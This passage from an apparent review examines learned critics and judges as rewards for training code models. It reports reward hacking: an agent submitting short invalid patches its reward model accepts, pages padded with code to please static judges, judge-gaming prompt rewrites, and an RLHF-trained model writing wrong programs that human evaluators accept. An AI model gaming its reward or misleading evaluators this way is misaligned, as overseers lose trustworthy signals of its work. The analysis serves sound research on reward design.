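Zhu and colleagues' main experiment used SkyworkRM without the checks or the transformation. Adding both in a separate experiment improved the 8B model's results on all four benchmarks and raised its average from 29.3% to 32.0%. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler while keeping the checks and transformation raised the average to 38.6%. Training the reward model on code pairs therefore added about 6.6 points, and the checks and transformation together added about 2.7.

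| Safeguard | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|
| Single code block, syntax check and ln(1 + e^z) | Together, 2.7 points with SkyworkRM |
| Pairs from a policy's own attempts, plus programs for other problems | Together, 6.6 points |
| Programs for other problems alone | AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.990, but no training run without them |
| KL penalty with weight 0.005 | Described as stabilizing, without figures |

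The improvement in AUC is less impressive than it looks because the evaluation set included programs written for other problems, which are easy to recognize as wrong. Even without the added examples, the reward model gave these programs an average score of −6.87, and raising their share from 30% to 50% left the AUC at 0.990. On a policy's real attempts at the DeepCoder problems, CodeScaler had an AUC of 0.879.

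The share of invalid programs fell from 30–37% to about 7% for the 8B model and 1.3% for the 14B model by step 250. It is unclear how much of this decline the syntax check caused, since no run omitted the check and a good reward model might have reduced broken code anyway.

Zhu and colleagues also tried Zeng and colleagues' looser rule for choosing pairs, which counts a program as correct if it passes more than 70% of the tests. The 8B model's average fell from 38.56% to 37.94%, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that partly correct programs make the labels noisier. But the whole drop came from MBPP, a benchmark of simple tasks, where the result fell by almost five points. Results on CodeContests and CodeForces improved, so the looser rule probably doesn't explain much of AceCodeRM's weakness on hard problems.

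The smallest version of CodeScaler, with 1.7 billion parameters, again shows that how well a reward model selects programs is a poor guide to how well it works as a training reward. When used to choose the best of eight programs, it averaged 38.2%, compared with 41.2% for SkyworkRM. But when used as a training reward, it brought the 8B model to 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for SkyworkRM with the checks and transformation. AceCodeRM likewise scored nine points lower than SkyworkRM on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, but both policies performed better when trained with AceCodeRM.

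### The claim of training without tests

Zhu and colleagues next combined the 24,000 DeepCoder problems with 20,000 that GPT-4o wrote, and trained the 8B model with each reward model.

| Reward model | Average after training on 44,000 problems |
|---|---|
| SkyworkRM (best checkpoint before training collapsed) | 30.98% |
| AceCodeRM | 32.43% |
| CodeScaler | 39.60% |

The figure for SkyworkRM is flattering, because a trainer without tests could not have identified the best checkpoint.

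Zhu and colleagues write that CodeScaler improved the base model by 14.64 points "without requiring any test cases". No tests ran during this training, but CodeScaler had been trained on programs labelled by tests, and those programs were attempts at the same DeepCoder problems that make up more than half of the set. Training on the DeepCoder problems alone improved the model by 13.60 points, so adding the 20,000 problems without tests gained only about one more. If this run also lasted 250 steps, with 128 problems per step, it used at most 32,000 problems, and a longer run might have gained more from the problems without tests.

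The original comparison on DeepCoder also gives CodeScaler an advantage, because CodeScaler was trained on test results for many of the 8B model's own attempts at those problems and may have memorized which approaches pass. The comparisons on KodCode and rStarCoder, two sets of machine-written problems, are fairer in this respect. There, the average score with CodeScaler was 0.64 to 2.18 points higher than with tests, depending on the problem set and model size.

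Tests are a weaker baseline on those two sets, however, because they too are machine-made. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an rStarCoder problem that asks for the number of ways to plant a flowerbed with exactly n flowers of one type in a row. The problem allows n up to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that recursively tries every arrangement needs about 33,000 paths for n = 9 and up to 10¹⁷ for n = 30, so it passes every test but could never finish the larger cases. A reward model trained on contests with thorough tests may have learned to give such programs low scores, though Zhu and colleagues don't report CodeScaler's score for this program.

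The quality of the original tests still matters. Zhu and colleagues trained another reward model on attempts labelled by KodCode's weaker tests, then used it to train the 8B model on rStarCoder. These are the results on the three benchmarks they report:

| Reward on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30% | 29.44% | 13.19% |
| Reward model trained on KodCode | 23.79% | 28.19% | 11.58% |
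| CodeScaler, trained on DeepCoder | 24.50% | 30.75% | 15.95% |

The reward model trained on weaker tests did worse than rStarCoder's own tests on two of the three benchmarks, so CodeScaler's advantage seems to depend on the good tests used to produce its labels. CodeScaler applies what it learned from those tests to problems that have poor tests or none.

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's advantage over tests to its graded scores. But tests can also give graded rewards. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes a method that gives partial credit based on test results, and reports that one model scored 3.53 points higher on average with it than with pass-or-fail rewards. The two papers use different models and benchmarks, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler only with pass-or-fail tests, so their results don't show whether a learned reward would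 beat tests with partial credit.

The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises using learned preference rewards only for secondary goals, such as reasoning quality, and making them depend on successful execution where possible. CodeScaler's results are a reason to relax this advice for problems without good tests, as long as similar problems have them.

### Exploitation or a poor signal

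As with Shum and colleagues' critic B, a weak result after training could come from exploitation or from a poor signal. Plotting the reward model's average score and the test results over the course of training helps to separate the explanations:

| Reward model's score | Test results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | The scores are a useful signal |
| Rises | Stay flat | The scores reward features unrelated to correctness |
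| Rises | Fall | Exploitation |
| Falls | Fall | Training has become unstable |

SkyworkRM's collapse on the 44,000 problems fits the last row. The responses became extremely long while the scores dropped rapidly, so the policy was losing reward as well as accuracy. Performance declined steadily with AceCodeRM but didn't collapse. That could be exploitation, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how AceCodeRM's scores changed.

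Zeng and colleagues' own experiments with AceCodeRM are similarly hard to interpret. They trained three models with 7 billion parameters and compared the reward model with tests. The averages cover several coding benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4% | 49.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2% | 55.3% | 55.9% |

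They observe that the reward model can lead to worse results than tests and attribute this to "potential reward hacking", but they show no reward curves. *RLAC* (2025) makes the same diagnosis from a single benchmark, HumanEval, on which the last model fell from 91.5% to 89.0% after training with AceCodeRM. It attributes the drop to the policy drifting away from the programs AceCodeRM had learned from, which made the effect of its noisy labels worse. That is plausible, but the drop amounts to four of HumanEval's 164 problems. The model trained on tests also solved one fewer problem, and the model trained with AceCodeRM improved by 3.2 points on MBPP.

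The base model provides better evidence of harm. After training with AceCodeRM, its score fell from 28.7% to 25.7% on LiveCodeBench and by more than three points on both full versions of BigCodeBench. Training with tests as the reward raised both BigCodeBench scores and barely changed the LiveCodeBench score. An uninformative reward should not favor worse programs so consistently, although instability could also have caused the decline.

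Zhu and colleagues extended the 8B model's CodeScaler run on DeepCoder from 250 to 650 steps, measuring CodeScaler's score and the share of correct programs every 50 steps. Both rose throughout, so the peak and decline that Gao and colleagues measured did not appear within 650 steps. Rising accuracy could still hide some exploitation if the model also learned to write wrong programs that score higher. Plotting the scores of wrong programs separately would show whether this happened.

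CodeScaler appears to have at least one bias that a policy could exploit, a preference for long programs. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which the top-scoring program was wrong. These programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring ones and contained 37% more words associated with algorithms. In 166 groups, the lowest-scoring program was correct, and these programs were much shorter than wrong programs that scored lowest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler overrates length.

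Part of this pattern may come from problem difficulty. Hard problems need longer programs and have more wrong attempts, so wrong winners would tend to be long even if CodeScaler ignored length. The reasoning written before wrong winners was also 38% longer, although CodeScaler scores only the extracted code. Comparing programs for the same problem controls for difficulty. In one such pair, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.53. If such pairs are common, a policy could gain reward by padding its code. Zhu and colleagues don't report how code length changed during the 650 steps.

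### Rules that are not learned

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, also replaced tests with rewards that don't run the code, and report that training was more stable. They used four rewards, none of which was a learned critic. The first checks only that the response contains code, and the second that the code parses. The third is the code's score from Pylint, a program that looks for likely defects and poor style. The fourth measures how similar the code is to a reference solution, by comparing short sequences of tokens and the structure of the programs.

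The study trained two diffusion language models, which start from a masked sequence and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. These models solved so few of the hard training problems that the test reward stayed near zero. The table gives the results for one of the models, DiffuCoder. A problem counted as solved only if three programs in a row passed all its tests.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
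|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Contains code | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| Pylint | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity to the reference | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |

Pylint led tests by 13 points on HumanEval, but a reward for containing any code at all came within two points of Pylint. That reward soon approaches its maximum and then provides almost no training signal, so most of Pylint's lead can't come from what it detects in the code. Training with tests may have damaged the model, or results may vary a lot between runs by chance. Ouyang and colleagues used one random seed and don't list the untrained models' results, so it's unclear which explanation is right. With the other model, Dream-Coder, Pylint led tests by only 1.8 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench.

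Ouyang and colleagues' experiments with combined rewards are more relevant to overoptimization. When they added the low-compute checks to the test reward, the total reward rose, but their separate plots of each component show that nearly all of the increase came from the checks, while the test component stayed low. DiffuCoder's result on LiveCodeBench fell from 14.9% with tests alone to between 8.4% and 10.8% with the combined rewards. Dream-Coder's rose with every combination, from 3.6% to as much as 11.1%, so adding the checks doesn't always do harm.

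Fixed rules avoid the errors of a learned model, but wrong code can easily satisfy them. For example, the guard clause that returns 0 for Ana's account gives the wrong answer, but it parses and defines all its names, and Pylint would not lower its score for the wrong answer.

### From contest programs to repository patches

CodeScaler receives the full contest program and a problem statement that specifies the input, the output and usually the limits. A patch shows only the changed lines and some surrounding code. The fix `email.lower()` is correct because the shop stores its accounts under lower-case addresses. The issue doesn't mention this fact, which may be recorded only in another file, so a critic given just the issue and the patch would lack the information to judge the fix.

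Zhu and colleagues' safeguards would also catch fewer of the errors that matter in a repository. The guard clause is syntactically valid and addresses the right issue, so neither the syntax check nor training on programs for other problems would expose it. Only labels from tests that check for the 40 euros could teach the critic to reject it. Labelling a policy's own attempts also takes more computation, because each one has to run in its repository's environment.

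An agent with a terminal has more ways to cheat for reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes wrong patches that pass because the tests are incomplete from those that pass because the agent exploited leaked information, such as the developers' fix found online. Zhu and colleagues' models wrote a single response and could not look for leaks, so their 650 steps without visible exploitation are evidence only about errors in scoring the code itself. The closest comparison on repositories is Shum and colleagues' agent trained on SWE-RM's score alone, which only matched the agent trained on tests.

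## Rewarding resemblance to the developer's patch

Every resolved issue on GitHub comes with the developer's fix, called the reference patch. This patch can supply facts that a critic lacks when it is given only the issue and the patch it is scoring. Some teams have therefore used the reference patch to compute the reward while hiding it from the policy.

### Textual similarity

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, rewarded a model for writing patches that looked like the developer's. The model received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, and answered with a set of edits in a single response. Edits in the wrong format earned −1. All others earned a score from a function in Python's standard library, which finds the stretches of text that two patches share and computes

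similarity = 2 · (characters in shared stretches) / (characters in both patches)

Because this reward needs no tests, Wei and colleagues could choose their training issues from about 11 million pull requests. They also tried a stricter reward that gave 1 for an exact copy of the developer's patch and 0 for anything else. The model almost never reproduced a patch exactly, so the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, and the resulting model repaired fewer issues.

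After 1,600 steps of training with the similarity reward, the model solved 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified when given the right files and one attempt per issue. The starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, solved 5.4%. Much of this gain came from formatting, since the starting model wrote only 12.2% of its edits in the required format and the trained one 95.6%. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions generated from the same pull requests is a fairer comparison because it formatted its edits just as well, and it solved 29.6%. The paper's main result, 41.0%, comes from writing 500 patches per issue and using tests to help choose among them, so the reward accounts for only part of it.

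Two attempts at Ana's bug show what textual similarity gets wrong. The developer's fix looks up `email.lower()`, and the first attempt leaves out one pair of parentheses:

```diff
-    account = accounts.get(email)
+    account = accounts.get(email.lower)
```

Python now searches for the method itself instead of the lower-case address. It never finds an account, so the function crashes for every customer, including those it used to serve correctly. The second attempt converts the address on a separate line:

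```diff
+    email = email.lower()
     account = accounts.get(email)
```

This does exactly what the developer's fix does. The table gives each patch's similarity to that fix, comparing diffs that show the whole function.

| Patch | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parentheses | No | 0.99 |
| Separate line | Yes | 0.71 |
| Guard clause | No | 0.71 |

If these three attempts formed a group, only the patch that crashes for everyone would have a positive advantage. The correct patch scores no better than the guard clause. Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and note that their reward may keep the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

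### A judge that reads both patches

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) instead used a language model to compare the patches. They trained general-purpose models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in several stages of reinforcement learning, ending with code repair. As in *SWE-RL*, each model received the issue and some files and wrote its edits in one response.

The judge was Kimi-Dev-72B, an open coding model. It read the issue, the files, the developer's patch and the new patch, and answered YES or NO. Wang and colleagues describe its score as the semantic similarity of the two patches, but their prompt asks whether the new patch resolves the issue and states that it need not match the reference. The full reward was:

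| Patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Same text as the developer's patch | 1 |
| Leaves the code unchanged | 0 |
| Cannot be parsed | −1 |
| Anything else | The judge's probability of YES |

That probability is always above zero, so even a hopeless edit gets a slightly higher reward than no edit. The policy made 16 attempts at each issue. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which Wei and colleagues had kept.

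The developer's patch gives the judge information that it would otherwise have to guess. For Ana's bug, the patch shows that the fault lies in the address used for the lookup. The judge can then detect that the guard clause leaves this fault in place, however sensible its comment sounds. Unlike a comparison of characters, the judge can also identify that converting the address on a separate line has the same effect as the developer's patch.

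The missing parentheses are harder to catch. The patch changes the same line in the same way as the developer's, so most of the evidence suggests that it is right, and the judge has to notice two missing characters. Suppose the judge scores this patch 0.95, the separate line 0.80 and the guard clause 0.10. The advantages are then +0.90, +0.50 and −1.40. Training makes the guard clause less likely, but it favors the broken near copy over the correct fix.

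A judge may also undervalue a correct patch because pull requests often include changes unrelated to the issue, and a patch without them can look incomplete beside the developer's. Wang and colleagues instructed the judge that the patches need not match, which should reduce this error, but they don't report how often it rejected correct patches.

### Comparing the two rewards

Wang and colleagues compared textual similarity with the judge's score by training an earlier version of their 14B model with each as the reward. They also tested a threshold that set every score below 0.5 to zero, in case low scores were mostly noise. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four attempts. The model received either the files that needed changing or the top four files from a search step.

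| Reward in training | Correct files | Files from search |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Textual similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Textual similarity with threshold | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge with threshold | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better reward and that the threshold helps only textual similarity. They take the second result to suggest that the judge's low scores still carry useful information. The differences are too small to establish much of this. The judge beats textual similarity by at most 1.1 points, or between five and six issues out of 500, and the threshold never changes a result by more than 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

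A threshold also prevents the policy from learning from a group in which every attempt at the issue scores below 0.5. It wouldn't help with Ana's bug, where all three patches have a textual similarity above 0.5.

The evidence that training helped at all is clearer, since every trained model did better than the starting model in both settings. The gains were 2.4 to 3.5 points with files from the search step, but only 0.9 to 1.3 points with the correct files. The training prompts included irrelevant files, so the models may have learned mainly to ignore them and learned only a little about writing better fixes.

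In the final models, the repair stage brought larger gains:

| Model | Before repair training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons first | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| 8B, reasoning optional | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| 14B, always reasons first | 39.6% | 43.1% |

When the 14B model wrote 32 patches for each issue and tests helped choose among them, it solved 53.8%.

Wang and colleagues report no reward hacking or instability in the repair stage, even without a KL penalty. But the stage lasted only 60 steps for the 8B models and 120 for the 14B model, and the judge was much larger than the policy. Their experiments with human preferences suggest that the judge's size matters. A policy trained on a 7B reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model. With the 7B model, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step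 350 despite a KL penalty. Averaging the loss over whole answers and limiting extreme rewards delayed this to step 950. In a separate experiment with a different policy, training with a 72B reward model needed none of these measures, and the best checkpoint came at step 600.

These experiments used chat answers rather than patches, but they suggest another explanation for the stable repair training. Training with a 72B judge might have stayed stable for 120 steps even if the judge had not seen the developer's patch. Repeating the run without the patch in the judge's prompt would show how much the patch contributed to stability.

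### Replacing the sandbox with a simulator

The two systems above had no terminal, so their policies never needed to run code while working. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a full agent without ever running the repository's code in the training loop. The agent's commands for reading, searching and editing files work normally. When the agent tries to run a program, a language model with 32 billion parameters predicts what the program would print.

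A second 32B model provides the reward. Its input includes the issue, the agent's patch, the developer's patch and the text of the tests. It reasons about what would happen if the tests ran, writes a simulated test report and gives a verdict of 1 or 0. Sun and colleagues used this verdict as the reward, halving it when the agent stopped without submitting. They used no KL penalty. They had trained the reward model on 21,000 examples from real test runs, half of them successes.

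Even when given the developer's patch and the tests, the reward model was often wrong. On attempts at SWE-bench Verified, it predicted the real test result correctly 75.4% of the time, and 22% of the patches it accepted had failed the tests. Together with its recall of 77.0%, these figures imply that it accepted about 27% of failing patches. A 72B version was only slightly more accurate, at 77.0%. Xu and colleagues' critic was nearly as accurate without a reference, but it was tested on different patches, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the reference helps.

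Training on this reward raised the 32B agent from 52.0% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 15 issues, and a 4B agent from 25.6% to 30.0%. Real tests determined these final results, so the improvement doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. But Sun and colleagues report no checks against real tests during training. They show the reward rising steadily, which would also happen if the agent were learning to exploit the reward model. They also did not train the same agent with real tests as the reward, so any loss in performance from replacing them is unknown.

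### Exploitation despite a reference

For a comparison run, Sun and colleagues replaced the reward model with a version that wrote its test report without reasoning first. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 training examples, leaving out the reasoning had lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 57.8%. After step 20 of the comparison run, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking and explain that the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted.

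Both versions of the reward model received the developer's patch and the tests, so giving the model a reference doesn't prevent exploitation if the model uses it poorly. The reward rule may have encouraged the short attempts, because an agent that ran out of turns could earn at most half the reward. Once the verdict depended little on the quality of the patch, submitting early was the safest choice.

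This is more specific evidence of exploitation than the collapse with Shum and colleagues' critic B, because Sun and colleagues identify what the agent learned to do. However, they plot the reward and the number of turns but not the test results, and they don't say what share of the short patches was invalid. They also compare only one run with each reward model.

### Where a reference is available

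The reward model removes the need to run tests, but someone still has to write them, because the model takes their text as input. Sun and colleagues collected 16,550 issues without building environments for them. They used these issues and older data sets to generate attempts for the agent to imitate. For reinforcement learning, they used only the older data sets, which have working environments. Like Xu and colleagues, they have therefore not shown that a learned reward can train an agent by reinforcement learning on issues where nobody can run the tests.

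Sun and colleagues report that the agent reached their highest score, 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified, when the reward model chose among eight attempts, compared with about 59% when critics from other teams chose. They say the reward model received the same input for this selection as in training, which would include the developer's patch and the tests. The other critics judge from the agent's trajectory, so the comparison favors the reward model.

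The simulator that predicts program output also reads the developer's patch, so its predictions could give the agent hints about the patch. In one test with a different agent, the solve rate fell from 68.4% with real output to 55.2% with the 32B simulator, so any help from hints was smaller than the harm from wrong predictions.

A judge that relies on the developer's patch can provide rewards for past issues, but it can't help a user choose among an agent's patches for a new issue, because no developer's patch exists yet.

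## Code that pleases its judge without working better

A request for a new web page comes with no developer's patch, and tests can't show whether the page looks good, so the team behind the Qwen models used language models as judges. Their paper, *The Verification Horizon*, reports that models trained with judges that only looked at a page and its code wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. Models trained with a judge that operated the page in a browser had higher test scores, and the length of their code stayed stable.

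### Judges that look at the page

The team's basic judge is static. It receives the user's request, the source code, any errors the browser reported, and screenshots of the page as it first appears, at full length and with hidden content opened. It scores the page from 0 to 10 on each item of a checklist. The checklists averaged 25.9 items, 37.7% of which concerned the page's functions. The rest covered content, visual design, layout, ease of use and technical points.

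About ten items per page therefore ask whether something works, which a screenshot can't show. The judge's instructions acknowledge this: "Dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code." An invented shopping page illustrates the difficulty. Its Save button should keep the customer's cart for the next visit:

```js
saveButton.addEventListener("click", () => {
  localStorage.setItem("cart", items);
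});
```

Clicking the button doesn't save the cart correctly, although the screenshot shows the button and the code appears to store the cart. Browser storage holds only text, so JavaScript converts each item in the cart to the useless text `[object Object]`. The correct code would store `JSON.stringify(items)`. A judge could notice this bug in three lines of code but could easily miss it among several hundred.

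Each additional feature of this quality gives the judge more apparent evidence that the page works, and the checklist doesn't penalize length. This may be why the models came to write more and more CSS, which controls a page's appearance, and JavaScript, which controls its behavior.

### A judge that operates the page

The interactive judge starts with a program that loads the page and extracts its structure, its state in the browser and the keys it responds to. A language model called the action planner then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form or pressing a key. A server carries out these actions in a real browser and records the screen, the changes to the page's structure and any error messages. Finally, a judge model scores the source code and frames from the recording against a checklist.

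On the shopping page, the planner might add an item to the cart, click Save and reload the page. The recording would then show an empty cart.

The planner writes all its actions in advance because choosing each one after seeing the result of the last would cost more and let errors accumulate. But this means it can't adjust to surprises, such as a dialog box that covers the next button, and the recording doesn't show features that the plan never uses. When the team also gave the planner the checklist, the ratings of both tested models rose by about 15 points on a scale centered on 1500, so the score depends partly on what the planner tries.

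### What the training runs establish

The team used reinforcement learning to train a model with each of three judges, called visual, hybrid and interactive. The first two are static. Judging by their names, the visual judge relies on screenshots and the hybrid judge also reads the code. In the training curves, the interactive judge produced the highest test scores with stable output length, while the static judges encouraged verbose code.

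The longer pages came with lower test scores, which is a stronger sign of exploitation than length alone, because a richer page needs more code. However, the paper discusses the curves without giving numbers or mentioning repeated runs, and it doesn't specify what graded the test pages. If the interactive judge graded them, the model trained on that judge had an advantage.

The paper attributes the stable length to the interactive judge rewarding the page's behavior rather than its source code. But this judge also reads the source code, so it could still give credit for code that merely looks functional. The recordings may prevent this by showing that such code doesn't work. Training with the recordings alone, and again with the code alone, would test this explanation. An appendix presented as an ablation of the judge's components doesn't include these runs and instead measures how much the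 scores vary when the team repeats individual steps.

Human evaluation provides some evidence that the interactive judge is useful. The team had a model write four pages for each request, used the judge to filter them, and fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. The model's score on an internal benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version. This second gain is less convincing because repeated measurements of an unchanged model on that benchmark differed by as much as 30 points. Choosing among four pages also puts little optimization pressure on a judge, and the paper doesn't report the same experiment with a static judge.

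### Good at ranking models, poor at comparing pages

Before training, the static judge looked reliable. The team had it score pages by eight models on 671 tasks and compared the results with human preferences. Spearman's correlation in the table measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical. The number of model pairs is derived from Kendall's τ, a related measure that the paper also reports.

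| Model used as judge | Spearman's correlation with the human ranking | Model pairs in the same order as the human ranking | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.81 | 24 of 28 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.91 | 25 of 28 | 34–36% |

Agreement below 50% suggests that ties counted as a third outcome, since a judge that usually preferred the worse page could hardly rank the models well. If the three outcomes were equally common, guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the judges may have been only slightly better than chance at comparing two pages. The judge that ranked the models better agreed with people less often on individual pages.

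Both results are possible because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of pages. Suppose one model always writes the better page and a judge picks that page only 55% of the time, with independent errors. Over 671 tasks, the better model still has about a 99.5% chance of winning most comparisons. Within a single task, reinforcement learning compares only a handful of attempts by the same model, so it can't average out the judge's errors in this way. Those attempts also probably differ less in quality than pages by eight different models.

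When the paper's interactive judge scored the same recordings five times, the ratings had a standard deviation of 8.5 points for one model and 11.4 for another. The paper concludes that the scores are stable enough to serve as a training reward. But each rating averages scores from 300 tasks, so if the errors are independent, the error on a single task is about 17 times larger.

A judge's systematic preference can do more damage than noise, which mostly slows learning, and it can go unnoticed if the judge ranks models well. Suppose three models write pages of 300, 500 and 700 lines, with stronger models writing longer pages. A judge that only counted lines would rank the models perfectly but be useless as a reward, because a policy could raise its score by adding lines that do nothing.

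A second static judge might not reveal the problem. The two Qwen judges ordered at least 27 of the 28 model pairs the same way, but each agreed with people on fewer pairs. The judges therefore made some of the same mistakes, and averaging their scores would not remove those mistakes.

Stricter instructions may not help much either. The team wrote a second prompt that told the judge to confirm that code produces the right result, instead of giving credit just because the code is there. This prompt lowered the scores and spread them further apart, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. If a prompt shifts and stretches the scores uniformly across all attempts at one task, group normalization cancels its effect completely.

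### Higher scores through wording alone

An agent's score from a judge can rise without any change to the agent's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much credit for certain standard terms. The rewritten instructions made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at identifying defects.

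This was prompt optimization rather than reinforcement learning, and the task apparently involved contract compliance checks, not code. The evidence is a single author's account of sets with fewer than 20 cases each. Still, it shows how easily a score can rise without better work when a judge rewards particular words.

Wahi also tried to correct a judge of code quality by changing its instructions. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and its ratings initially matched the reference ratings on 25 of them. With tighter definitions, limits on the scores for known defects and added verification steps, it still matched on only 23 to 25. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised this to 28. This result doesn't show that changing the order of the output solves the problem, because the improvement is small and another model had produced the reference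 ratings for 39 of the directories.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a judge's preferences for wording and format affect reinforcement learning, though only on text tasks. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and tracked the original score separately. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while the original score stalled or fell.

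One result suggests that a different judge can also fail to detect the damage. A model trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3% without the bonus. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the learned habits also raised the score from that judge. On medical questions, however, the model trained with the bonus did worse on both measures.

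### People as judges of programs

People can be misled too, according to an earlier experiment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems and asked people to judge the programs it wrote before and after training.

One study had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so it used a reward designed to imitate human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments. The full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem and defined whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with human judgments.

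Ten students with Python experience then judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and earned more for correct answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong human judgments | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that people accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The student evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Nine of the ten students made more errors when judging the trained model's programs, but with so few evaluators the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Less effort doesn't explain the errors, since the students spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

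The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students found the logic harder to follow and relied more on tests. In the examples Wen and colleagues describe, these programs passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the student found its error in a clearly separated function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the student wrote.

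### Later criticism of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found flaws in its setup. The training program cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which truncated 30% to 35% of them. It also limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code without helper functions, whether or not such code misled anyone.

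Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment without these limits, but they did repeat a part of the study in which a model answered questions about stories. The original setup usually gave the model too little of each story to work out the answer, and it never gave the reward model any of the story. With a newer model, full stories and other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It was also absent when they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original result.

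Their criticism of the programming result is milder. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting off text is common in popular training software and stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended.

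Another run in the original study suggests that the reward mattered. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, more programs were correct, and people's acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. If this run had the same token limits, which seems likely, the limits alone can't explain why people accepted so many more wrong programs. The limits might still explain part of the change in style.

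These results make reading a sample of the highest-scoring code a weaker safeguard for trainers who use a critic. If training favors errors that are hard to see, a quick reading will become less reliable as training continues. The students could run the programs but still made more mistakes, because they tried only a few simple inputs.

### What to expect in repository patches

None of these experiments used a critic's score as the reward for training an agent to repair a repository, so the claim that a critic would change the appearance of patches in the same way is an inference.

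One reason to expect this is that judges of existing code already reward features that an agent could easily add. CodeScaler tended to overrate long programs. Wahi describes a library that had production passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error in its parsing functions. The code-quality judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. The judge identified what the code did but counted a fault as a strength. A judge could make the same mistake about the guard clause that turns Ana's balance into 0. Wahi chose the library to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't indicate how common such errors are.

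The direction of the change is harder to predict. The web pages grew longer, Wen and colleagues' programs became denser, and Sun and colleagues' agent submitted short, invalid patches. Which changes raised the score depended on what each judge or reward did not check. A patch critic might reward extra comments, extra checks and edits to more files, but one trained mostly on short successful fixes might reward small, incomplete patches.

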